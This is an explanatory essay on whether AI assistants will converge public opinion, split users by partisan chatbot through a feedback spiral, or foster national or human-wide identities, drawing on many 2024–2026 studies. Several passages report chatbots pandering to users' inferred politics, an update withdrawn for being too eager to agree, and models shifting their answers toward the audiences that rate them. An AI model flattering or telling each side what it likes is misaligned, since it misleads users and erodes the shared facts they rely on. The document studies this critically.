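*AI Pandering* reports a similar experiment that points the other way. Language models played users with various political personas, without stating their ideology, and held long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The study found consistent evidence that the chatbots tailored what they presented to the politics they inferred. Both findings could be true. If a chatbot answers most people at −2 but shifts to +3 for someone at +9, it has pandered to him, but by Burn-Murdoch's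 formula he still moves inward, to +7.8. He has also read something quite different from what his neighbour read, so the same conversation can make his opinions more moderate and reduce common ground.

### The price of consensus

Matthews is hopeful about convergence, but he also describes the failings of the network-news era. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged segregation by riding buses through the South. Within a few years, to Smith's annoyance, journalists could say the same things without trouble, because the country and its news organisations had changed. Vox adds that the same media helped the US government to wage the Vietnam War on false pretences.

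The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, expects assistants to have a similar effect. He calls the chatbot "a digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS presenter who ended his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". He welcomes some effects, citing a Brennan Center for Justice report in which chatbots pushed back gently on theories of election fraud. But he warns of a new groupthink, because models have a built-in bias toward conventional wisdom and the public has learned to treat every "fringe" view as bad.

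Mihm argues that a model's answers tend toward the middle because it produces the most likely answer given its training text. This is only partly right. A model trained only to predict text would often follow an angry post with another angry post, because that is often the most likely continuation. Much of the even tone comes from rules that companies apply in later training, so companies partly choose the centre that people converge on, and they can change it.

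Shared errors are the most serious harm. The reasoning comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If 1,001 people each independently have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Real citizens are never fully independent, since they read the same papers and talk to each other, so the actual loss would be smaller. But an assistant that gave everyone the standard view of American mortgages in 2006 would have wrongly reassured a great many people at once.

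Hvylya reports that Williams accepts this risk. He writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that assistants might reduce the diversity of views in society. From Arse to Elbow argues more sharply that centrists like assistants because assistants marginalize other views, some of which will turn out to be correct.

The consensus that assistants repeat can also be out of date. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Shelly Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for recent business books and receiving a list from Claude that began with Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, a 2005 book in praise of globalisation. She thinks the list reflects a centre-left consensus that has faded in public life but survives in the models' training text. One list is weak evidence, but her worry connects with one in Vox, that chatbots are taking revenue from the news organisations whose reporting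 they draw on. That would leave the chatbots with less new material to correct the old.

Roper is more skeptical of the gatekeepers than of the experts. He argues that assistants have replaced one set of media owners with another that is less interested than the average newspaper in holding power to account, and notes that Google has begun testing changes to publishers' headlines in its search results. Vox's worst case is an authoritarian government that programs the main assistants to support its own account of events. Both dangers are greater because a few central systems answer everyone, which is the feature Matthews finds hopeful.

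### Agreement on facts and the sense of belonging

Even if assistants led most citizens to believe the same true things without these costs, those citizens might not feel they belonged together. Two neighbours in Belfast can agree on what soldiers did on a particular day in 1972 and still regard themselves as members of different nations. Burn-Murdoch's survey items concern policy and beliefs, so they could not show whether people on opposite sides came to like each other more, let alone feel more like compatriots.

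People also come to feel they belong to a group partly by reaching agreement with each other. Janet Connor of Leiden University examines Polis, a platform that collects the public's opinions, computes where they overlap, and has experimented with language models. She argues that its developers have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds. The Minnesota coalition that Farrell and Han describe survived its disagreement over abortion because its members had years of practice at talking with each other. Private conversations with an assistant would not give them that practice.

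Television also addressed viewers as members of a country. An American who watched Cronkite heard about "our" troops and "our" president, and knew that other Americans were watching too. Assistants serve users across the world, and the facts that Matthews expects people to share would be much the same in Ottawa and Mumbai. A Canadian and an Indian who ask ChatGPT why prices are rising may read nearly identical explanations, but that won't make them feel more like fellow citizens.

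## The case that people will divide by the assistant they choose

In Burn-Murdoch's formula, people move toward a chatbot whose politics never change. But companies keep training their assistants after release, partly on users' reactions, so users can also change their assistant's politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* how this could lead the left and the right to rely on increasingly different models. They call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral", where alignment means training a model to behave as people want.

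In the spiral, people's politics influence which assistant they choose, their feedback changes the assistant, and the change influences who chooses it next. Suppose that slightly more Republicans than Democrats use one assistant. Users approve of answers that suit them, the company trains the next version on their ratings, and that version suits Republicans a little better. A rival with slightly more Democratic users drifts the other way, even if nobody at either company intends this.

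The spiral doesn't require personalization either. Everyone who uses one assistant could get the same answers and share common ground with each other, but lose it with people who use the rival assistant. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had already warned that people might seek out AI systems that reinforce their beliefs. Törnberg and colleagues add that the systems would shift toward their users' beliefs.

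### Politics and the choice of assistant

The main evidence for the first link is an experiment in a 2026 working paper by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. As Törnberg and colleagues describe it, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose among the systems, with money at stake for accuracy. Participants saw either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and began with either political or general knowledge questions.

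Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. The payment mainly makes it less likely that people knowingly picked a worse model because it agreed with them. The results don't establish that loyalty outweighed money, because a participant who believes Grok is more truthful would also choose it to earn more.

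Overall, 71% of people also returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of about 77% among people who saw brand names and 65% among those who didn't, so branding seems to strengthen the habit but not create it. Some of the habit may not be political, since people also return to a model because it works well.

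In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo asked 293 US adults to check news headlines with their choice of two chatbots, both built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones, and the researchers instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. The menu didn't mention ideology, but it listed examples of each bot's sources, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

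The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning bot attracted 64.2% of conservatives. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, who might have split evenly if politics were the only consideration. Many people probably found one list of outlets more familiar or reliable. The study offered no neutral bot, so it can't show how many people would have preferred one.

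Choosing a like-minded fact-checker did little harm here. When a bot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.85 on a five-point scale, and by 0.78 in a separate study in which 412 people used both bots in turn. Whether the bot shared a person's politics made no difference to these corrections, and only a small difference for some true headlines that favoured the other party.

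But He and colleagues had told both bots to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and both usually gave the correct verdict. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about one point, so they followed its mistakes as readily as its corrections. The right-leaning bot made this mistake somewhat more often, labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the other bot. People who use different assistants can still share the same facts as long as both assistants are accurate.

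Sorting also occurs outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the study Vox described, examines fact-check requests on X. Users who asked Grok to check a claim were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots answer on the same platform, so convenience is unlikely to explain the difference. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Knowing that Perplexity had written a fact-check had no such effect.

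However, the assistants with the clearest partisan followings still have few users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 44% used ChatGPT. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 8% used Grok and 6% used Claude. Shortly before the midterms, only 8% of adults were taking election questions to any assistant, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The AP-NORC poll found 21%, but it also counted people who only planned to do so.

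### How an audience changes a model

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues took identical copies of a model and gave them feedback from opposite audiences. They used three openly available models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the "B" is roughly the model's size in billions of weights, and all three are small compared with the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

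The researchers simulated the users who gave feedback, basing their preferences on OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions. Each of 50 simulated users then preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular. The users were 90% Democratic for one copy of the model and 90% Republican for the other. The researchers trained each copy with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair.

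They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. Averaged over five training runs per model, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones. If 55% of Republicans give one answer and 45% another, real Republican feedback would be mixed, but every simulated Republican backs the majority answer when it is among the candidates. No big assistant seems likely to have a 90/10 audience, either. Törnberg and colleagues present the design as a stress test, not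 as an estimate of what is happening to commercial products.

Feedback on some subjects can also change a model's answers on others. In a stricter test, the researchers removed a whole policy area, such as foreign affairs, from the training questions and then tested the copies on it. Across four such areas, the two Qwen copies still differed on an average of 39.8% of questions, and the differences followed party lines. Mistral showed a steady effect mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt. A company that ignored feedback about immigration might therefore still see its assistant's answers on immigration drift.

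In a smaller Qwen model, getting feedback from 50 simulated users per question instead of 10 also increased the share of differing answers, from 20.6% to 32.9%, though the users' opinions were no more extreme. This test had only one run per condition.

A single model might instead learn to give each party the answers it likes. When the researchers labelled each piece of feedback with the user's party, Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen on only 3% to 4%. In the main experiment, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most. This hints at a trade-off, in which a company could keep the whole country on one assistant by telling each side what it likes, but the division would then be inside the product, where it is harder to see. The evidence is thin, with one run per model, but it fits an audit cited by Timoneda,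 in which models toned down their liberal bias for users who said they were conservative.

Companies say little about how they use feedback, but one incident shows that users' reactions can noticeably change an assistant and that its developer can reverse the change. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made its model too eager to agree. The company said it would rely less on short-term feedback in future. Users complained about that update because the flattery was obvious, but a slow drift toward their own tastes might draw fewer complaints, because the people best placed to notice it would like it.

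### When the loop feeds itself

Törnberg and colleagues built a simulation with 5,000 users and four models to see what happens when choice and feedback repeatedly influence each other. Users have fixed positions on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), half clustered around −0.4 and half around +0.4. The models start near the centre with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks a model and is more likely to pick one close to their own position. Each model then moves 5% of the way toward the average feedback from its users and 1% of the way back toward the centre.

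The models drifted apart and their audiences separated. A model's starting position almost determined its final one (correlation 0.974), so a tiny initial lean could become a lasting one. Shuffling the feedback, so that each model learned from a random mix of users, removed most of the divergence. The models therefore drifted apart mainly because each one learned from its own audience, and not because of sorting alone.

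The result depends heavily on α, the number that sets how strongly political fit affects a user's choice. At α = 0, people ignore politics when they choose. If two models stand at equal distances d on either side of the centre, the gap g between the parties in choosing one of them is:

g = tanh(αd)

The value of tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The experiment's first gap was 10.3 points, or g = 0.103. Törnberg and colleagues tried d = 0.10, which gives α = atanh(0.103) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.03. A user would then pick the closer model about 55% of the time, and a user from the other side would pick that same model about 45%.

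With d = 0.05, the same gap gives α = 2.07. Both values of d are assumptions, and the experiment can't show which value of α is right because it measures only the product of α and d. People who care a little about a large difference between models make the same choices as people who care a lot about a small one. To separate α from d, researchers would have to measure how far apart users think the models are.

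A version with only two models shows why this matters. Suppose the gap is 19.9 points, so that about 60% of the right-hand model's users lean right and 40% lean left. Their average position is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4, or about +0.08. If the model stands at +0.10, its audience is more moderate than it is, and feedback draws it back toward the centre. If it stands at +0.05, the same audience pulls it further out. The four combinations that Törnberg and colleagues consider work out as follows:

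| Gap between parties | Assumed d | Implied α | Audience's average position | Model moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.04 | inward |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | 0.04 | inward |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | 0.08 | inward |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | 0.08 | outward |

Only the last combination starts a spiral, and the main simulation uses α = 4.0, which is close to it. The main simulation leaves out users' habit of returning to the same model, which can tip borderline cases into divergence. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence fits outcomes on both sides of the threshold, and they don't predict that the market will split.

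The third link has not been tested directly. The choice experiment involved existing brands, and nobody has shown that people would notice the differences that feedback created between two copies of a model, or switch assistants because of them. Törnberg and colleagues propose offering people the two copies without labels and seeing which they choose.

### Assistants built for one side

Some companies have given their assistants a political identity. The conservative social networks Gab and Truth Social offer chatbots called Arya and Truth Search, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests in late 2025 that gave two political quizzes to these three chatbots and four mainstream ones.

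Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot refused to rate the parties or gave both 50. But it was a poor product. Its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when the researchers repeated them, and it garbled some, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree". Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets, often for articles barely related to the question, and still scored as liberal, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology. An owner can change the sources an assistant cites more easily than its answers.

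Grok had moved to the right on one of two quizzes since earlier testing, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings links the shift to changes in Grok's training. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead, a change that required no audience feedback.

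Multiple-choice quizzes are a crude measure because they don't resemble the way people use chatbots, as Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) points out. Other methods have given conflicting results for Grok. *AI’s Political Architecture*, by Andrew Hall of Stanford, reports a study he did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans judged models' answers to contentious questions and rated Grok the most left-wing of the models available by late summer 2025. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research that found tendencies toward conservative nationalism in Grok and progressive values in Google's Gemini. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, found that Grok and Arya leaned left more often than not, while Gemini gave both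 sides in 93% of cases.

The sharpest difference between models so far comes from an October 2026 test by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), when GPT named a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%), and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). Each also refused several hundred times. The two agreed in fewer than 10% of races, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

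Few voters would have received this advice, because the test used the developer interface, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. The models' sources also differed. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in Grok's search results for 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, its test can't separate their effects.

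The public reputation of these companies doesn't closely follow what their models write. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point difference in 2024, although Republicans would have more reason to dislike the company if people judged assistants by their answers. The shift coincided with the change of government in Washington and may reflect how people see the companies' relations with the new administration. This makes the third link doubtful, since people might not notice a gradual change in an assistant's answers. But it suggests that people could quickly divide by assistant, without any spiral, when a company or its owner publicly takes a side.

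### Whether the split can be avoided

Brookings thinks some political bias in assistants is inevitable, but overt politicization is not. It recommends more varied raters, safeguards that are harder to evade and a shared industry standard for measuring bias. It opposes both government demands for more conservative models and the creation of rival "anti-woke" ones. Its tests are somewhat encouraging, since Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer the quizzes. Government pressure may work against this. A presidential order limits federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality", but Nextgov notes that the Pentagon adopted Grok without asking for a more neutral version.

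Users' tastes may also give companies with broad audiences a commercial reason to keep their assistants in the political middle. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* discusses research in which partisans preferred answers that leaned their way to answers that leaned the other way, but both parties liked neutral answers best. It also cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their views, even though those chatbots left them less informed. The two findings may both hold, because a person can rate a balanced answer highly when comparing texts and still enjoy talking to a chatbot that agrees with them.

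Some people might welcome a choice of assistants with different politics. Hall told Stanford's business school that such a choice would lower the stakes, since no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also worried that people would then hear only what they already believed.

Törnberg and colleagues propose changing the feedback itself. In a test with the smallest Qwen model, they replaced part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population:

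| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the two copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is roughly what chance produces in this setup. This also supports the main experiment, which did not compare copies with the same audience. But the researchers ran each condition only once.

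Pooling would be harder outside the laboratory, where competing companies would make the two copies. A company could instead weight its own users' ratings so that each party counted equally, but it would need to know or guess those users' politics. A company that markets its assistant to conservatives would have little reason to weight ratings this way. Törnberg and colleagues therefore suggest common reference data, independent audits and public bodies that collect feedback, perhaps with help from regulators.

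They also point out that pooling still requires political decisions about whose preferences count toward the common standard and how to protect minority views. A standard that balances Democrats and Republicans would leave out Americans who are neither, and a country with eight parties would need a different design.

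## The case that assistants will build new shared identities

The feedback spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe would widen an existing division. Assistants might also strengthen a weak identity or create a new one. A government could sponsor an assistant that tells citizens a national story, as schools do. Hundreds of millions of people could pick up the same way of speaking from the same few models. Or people of every party and country could come to feel they have more in common with each other than with machines.

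### Assistants with a national mission

Governments and companies call a model "sovereign" when a country treats it as its own. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model is sovereign if domestic companies or institutions develop it, its training data reflect the country's language, culture and values, and its sponsors present it as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models. HyperClovaX, from the South Korean company Naver, is a clear example. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, thinks the idea of sovereign models may lead governments around the world to challenge American and Chinese companies over who owns these tools.

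Some sponsors hope that such models will preserve an identity. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, notes that traditions are fading in some countries as young people adopt global norms, and suggests that governments may see a culturally aligned model as a way to support "cultural continuity", particularly in education, public communication and youth engagement. NVIDIA, which would sell more chips if every country trained its own model, has promised countries that sovereign AI will codify "your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes this promise and argues that talk of preserving culture can hide the exploitation of the workers who label the data.

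Unlike a global assistant, a national one could address its users as members of one country, as Walter Cronkite addressed his viewers. It would also be available whenever a citizen wondered why her street was named after a general, whereas a schoolbook reaches her for only a few years.

In practice, national projects have quite different aims. According to *Sovereign AI* (2025), India's IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.14 billion, combines public spending on computing power with tools that private firms build for Indian conditions. These tools include a Sarvam AI language model and Bhashini, a translation platform that opens digital services to speakers of many languages. Translation could strengthen the nation by including more people, since a Tamil speaker and a Hindi speaker could use the same service, but it would also reduce their need for a common language.

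The United Arab Emirates has partnered with Microsoft and a local company, Core42, aiming to have the first fully AI-native government by 2027. Its "sovereign" cloud therefore depends partly on an American supplier. Some models that count as sovereign under the three criteria are adapted from Llama 3, which the American company Meta trained. A sponsor can add local data to such a model, but much of what it learned earlier probably remains.

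China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require every AI service offered to the public to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism. They prohibit content that harms the nation's image, incites separatism or undermines national unity. A company that finds illegal content must remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. Officials can also take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

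The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, turns these principles into tests. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. Companies may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. They must also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". A predecessor of the standard included guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it. The translators doubt that the strictest requirements are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

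These rules protect an identity more than they build one, since most of them concern what an assistant must not write. But they address the main weakness of national assistants elsewhere, that people may not use them. An Indian who prefers ChatGPT to Sarvam's model can use ChatGPT instead. Unless a government restricts foreign products, its own has to win users on quality, and a patriotic tone won't help much with practical tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

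### National histories without a national model

Global assistants may already tell different national stories without any government asking them to. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, in twelve languages, who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and collected 75,896 usable answers. Russians, for example, credit the radio to Alexander Popov, whom they honour every year on Radio Day, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi.

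The models named Popov in 85% of answers to questions in Russian, but in only about half of answers in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often when it was in Portuguese. Famous claimants such as Alexander Graham Bell, the Wright brothers and Marconi appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language. After adjusting for the length of the answer and other factors, Guey and colleagues found that asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming him by 1.8. At that rate, a claimant otherwise named in half of answers would be named in 64%.

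The effect was larger for claimants with more official commemoration, such as a banknote, a museum or a public holiday. The Soviet state promoted Popov as the inventor of radio, and the text its campaign left behind probably still influences what chatbots write in Russian. If so, a government can influence foreign assistants without building its own, though this may take decades.

Guey and colleagues interpret this as a form of "banal nationalism", the sociologist Michael Billig's term for everyday reminders of the homeland that people barely notice, such as a flag hanging outside a post office. The comparison is reasonable, but the differences between languages are modest. Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor. Marconi appeared almost everywhere, so someone who asks in Russian usually reads about both men, while someone who asks in Danish may read only about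 Marconi. The audit measured only what models wrote, so it cannot show that anyone became more attached to Russia.

These differences also follow languages, whose borders often don't match those of states. A student in Lisbon who asks in Portuguese is more likely to read about Santos-Dumont, Brazil's hero. If assistants strengthen a community in this way, it may be the community of Portuguese speakers. Citizens of a country with several languages could also learn somewhat different histories from the same product.

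A model can also treat users as typical members of a nation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models with and without a statement of the user's country. Naming a country moved all three models' answers 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations toward collectivist values, which put the group ahead of the individual. Using the user's native language moved Claude further in that direction and Gemini back the other way. Someone who disagrees with her country's customs but mentions where she lives when asking for advice may therefore get advice that suits those customs better than it suits her.

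The developer matters as well as the language. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) describes a test in which researchers asked a range of models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe prominent political figures. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different parts of the world, and the same model's judgements differed between languages. Even the Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one. These differences don't show that developers meant to promote a worldview, because companies in different countries also train on different text.

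National framing can also erase an identity that crosses borders. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Jingpo, known in Myanmar as the Kachin. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about a cross-border tie and, separately, an open question that gave it a chance to mention the same tie. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, reduced the people to a minority within one state in 62.6% of its answers in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 10.1% of its answers in English.

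The models often gave such an account even when they had answered the yes-or-no question correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain it. China's rules on national unity might, but Sun and colleagues point to the written record. In the 1950s the Chinese state sorted its population into official ethnic categories, and much of the writing about these groups since then uses those categories. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of nine human annotators (a correlation of 0.75 on 144 answers). An assistant that builds a shared Chinese identity in this way weakens the identity a Jingpo teenager already shares with her cousins in Myanmar.

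### A common way of speaking

People can often tell where someone comes from by how they speak. Anderson argued that printing helped to make nations partly by creating common written languages. If millions of people talk to the same model every day, they may begin to sound like it and like each other.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts and recorded which words the models added most. "Delve" was at or near the top. Then they transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only unscripted conversation because scripts could include text pasted from a chatbot. They estimated how the use of each word would have changed without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before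 its release in November 2022.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% above that estimate. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sport. By the latest months of data, up to April 2026, the share had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology and 35% below it in a general sample of podcasts. Other words typical of the models' writing, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

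In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Each person's synonym was assigned at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, but the session was short and all the participants were native English speakers.

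Use of "delve" probably fell because OpenAI's later models used it less and people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Less exposure would explain a return to the earlier level, but a fall below it suggests that speakers were avoiding the word. Yakura and colleagues suggest that they wanted to sound authentic.

This is a serious problem for the idea that vocabulary picked up from AI models will mark a new community. A word can signal membership only if people recognise it, and people who recognised "delve" apparently didn't want to belong to the group it marked. The words that lasted may have done so because hardly anyone noticed where they came from. They make English speakers a little more alike, but give them no reason to feel more alike. And because the same models serve London, Lagos and Sydney, any community that formed would be larger than a nation.

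### Machines as a common opponent

Psychologists who study prejudice have long argued that people treat outsiders better once they see them as members of a larger "we", an idea called the common ingroup identity model. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) reasoned that robots could have this effect because a Christian and a Muslim seem much alike when compared with a machine. They tested the idea in six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

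In one experiment, 323 people read an article claiming either that robots were taking human jobs or that the threat was a myth. Those who read about the threat expressed slightly less prejudice against immigrants and other groups, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In another, 599 people rated how acceptable members of such groups would be as doctors, politicians or a child's spouse. The half who also rated a humanoid robot for these roles scored the human groups about eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In a third, participants handed out bonuses in an imaginary community. They gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots.

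The last two studies tested whether a stronger sense of common humanity explained these results. In one, people who had written about robots identified with more human groups than people who had written about an anxious moment or their breakfast, but they were no less prejudiced. The other study, with 607 participants, found both broader identification and less prejudice. Jackson and colleagues put the average effect across all their studies at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. The spouse-and-doctor result may also be partly due to contrast, since almost any human seems acceptable in those roles compared with a robot.

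In Jackson and colleagues' own data from 37 countries, however, explicit prejudice grew more where automation had advanced fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment partly explained the link. They suggest that people unite against robots when they see robots as a rival social group, but turn against each other when they see automation only as an economic change, like self-checkout tills.

Later research strengthens the pessimistic side. Across eight studies, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, found that people who felt threatened by robots were generally less willing to help others. One experiment, with 400 people, adapted the news articles that Jackson and colleagues had used. The threat made people less willing to help members of other groups but not members of their own. The experiment isn't an exact replication, because it measured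 helping and the original measured prejudice, but a growing sense of common humanity should have made people more willing to help other groups.

The two teams also disagree about what shared fear does. Xu and colleagues argue that it unites people when there seems to be enough for everyone and all feel equally at risk. Automation may meet neither condition, since jobs become scarcer and some workers lose theirs long before others. An office worker whose job is at risk may not feel much solidarity with a plumber whose job is safe.

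People are also unlikely to see assistants as opponents, because most users chose to use one and find it helpful, and assistants are trained to be agreeable. Simply interacting with a machine might still remind people that they are human, and *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* links experience of AI to a stronger sense of belonging to humanity. But this correlation doesn't show which came first, and people who already feel like citizens of the world may be keener to try new technology.

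AI data centres have become a more concrete shared enemy. Mihm wrote in September 2026 that Democrats and Republicans had found common ground in their "shared hatred" of the buildings. He offered no polling, and mentioned the agreement mainly because it is rare enough to make news. One person can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill and another because he distrusts technology companies, and they can go on disliking each other's party. But unlike private use of a chatbot, a campaign against a data centre requires neighbours to turn up at the same planning meeting, where they can see who else came, much as the members of ISAIAH did in Minnesota.

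### Belonging among people who cannot see each other

People need very little to form a sense of belonging, so using an assistant in private doesn't rule it out. Jackson and colleagues cite classic experiments in which researchers divided strangers by the toss of a coin or the colour of a name tag. People rated their own group more highly and gave its members more money. But they had been given a label, and they knew that some of the others shared it and some did not.

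"ChatGPT user" is a weak label because so many people use ChatGPT that it hardly sets anyone apart. "Grok user" might work better, but given Grok's Republican following, it would reinforce partisan identity rather than national identity. Assistant users also lack the rough idea of what others are reading that Anderson's newspaper readers had.

PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment in which two people felt more distant from each other when a robot agreed with one and disagreed with the other. They felt closer when it treated both alike, and closest when a robot shaped like a lamp disagreed with both. This presumably works only if each person can see how the robot treats the other. Two people who consult an assistant separately would therefore avoid the resentment of unequal treatment, but they would also miss the bond that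 comes from being treated alike.

A state could supply some of the missing knowledge. Chinese law holds every public assistant to the same rules, so a user in Chengdu can guess roughly what assistants tell people in Harbin about Taiwan. This is closer to what a newspaper gives its readers than anything ChatGPT offers. But she also knows the law constrains the answers, so she can't tell how many readers believe them.

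## Did newspapers, radio and television create national identity?

The fear that assistants will weaken the nation depends on the belief that shared media once strengthened it. The best-known argument for that belief is Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983). He called the nation imagined because an American will never meet more than a handful of other Americans, yet is sure that the rest are going about their lives. He wanted to explain how people became so sure.

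### Anderson's account of print

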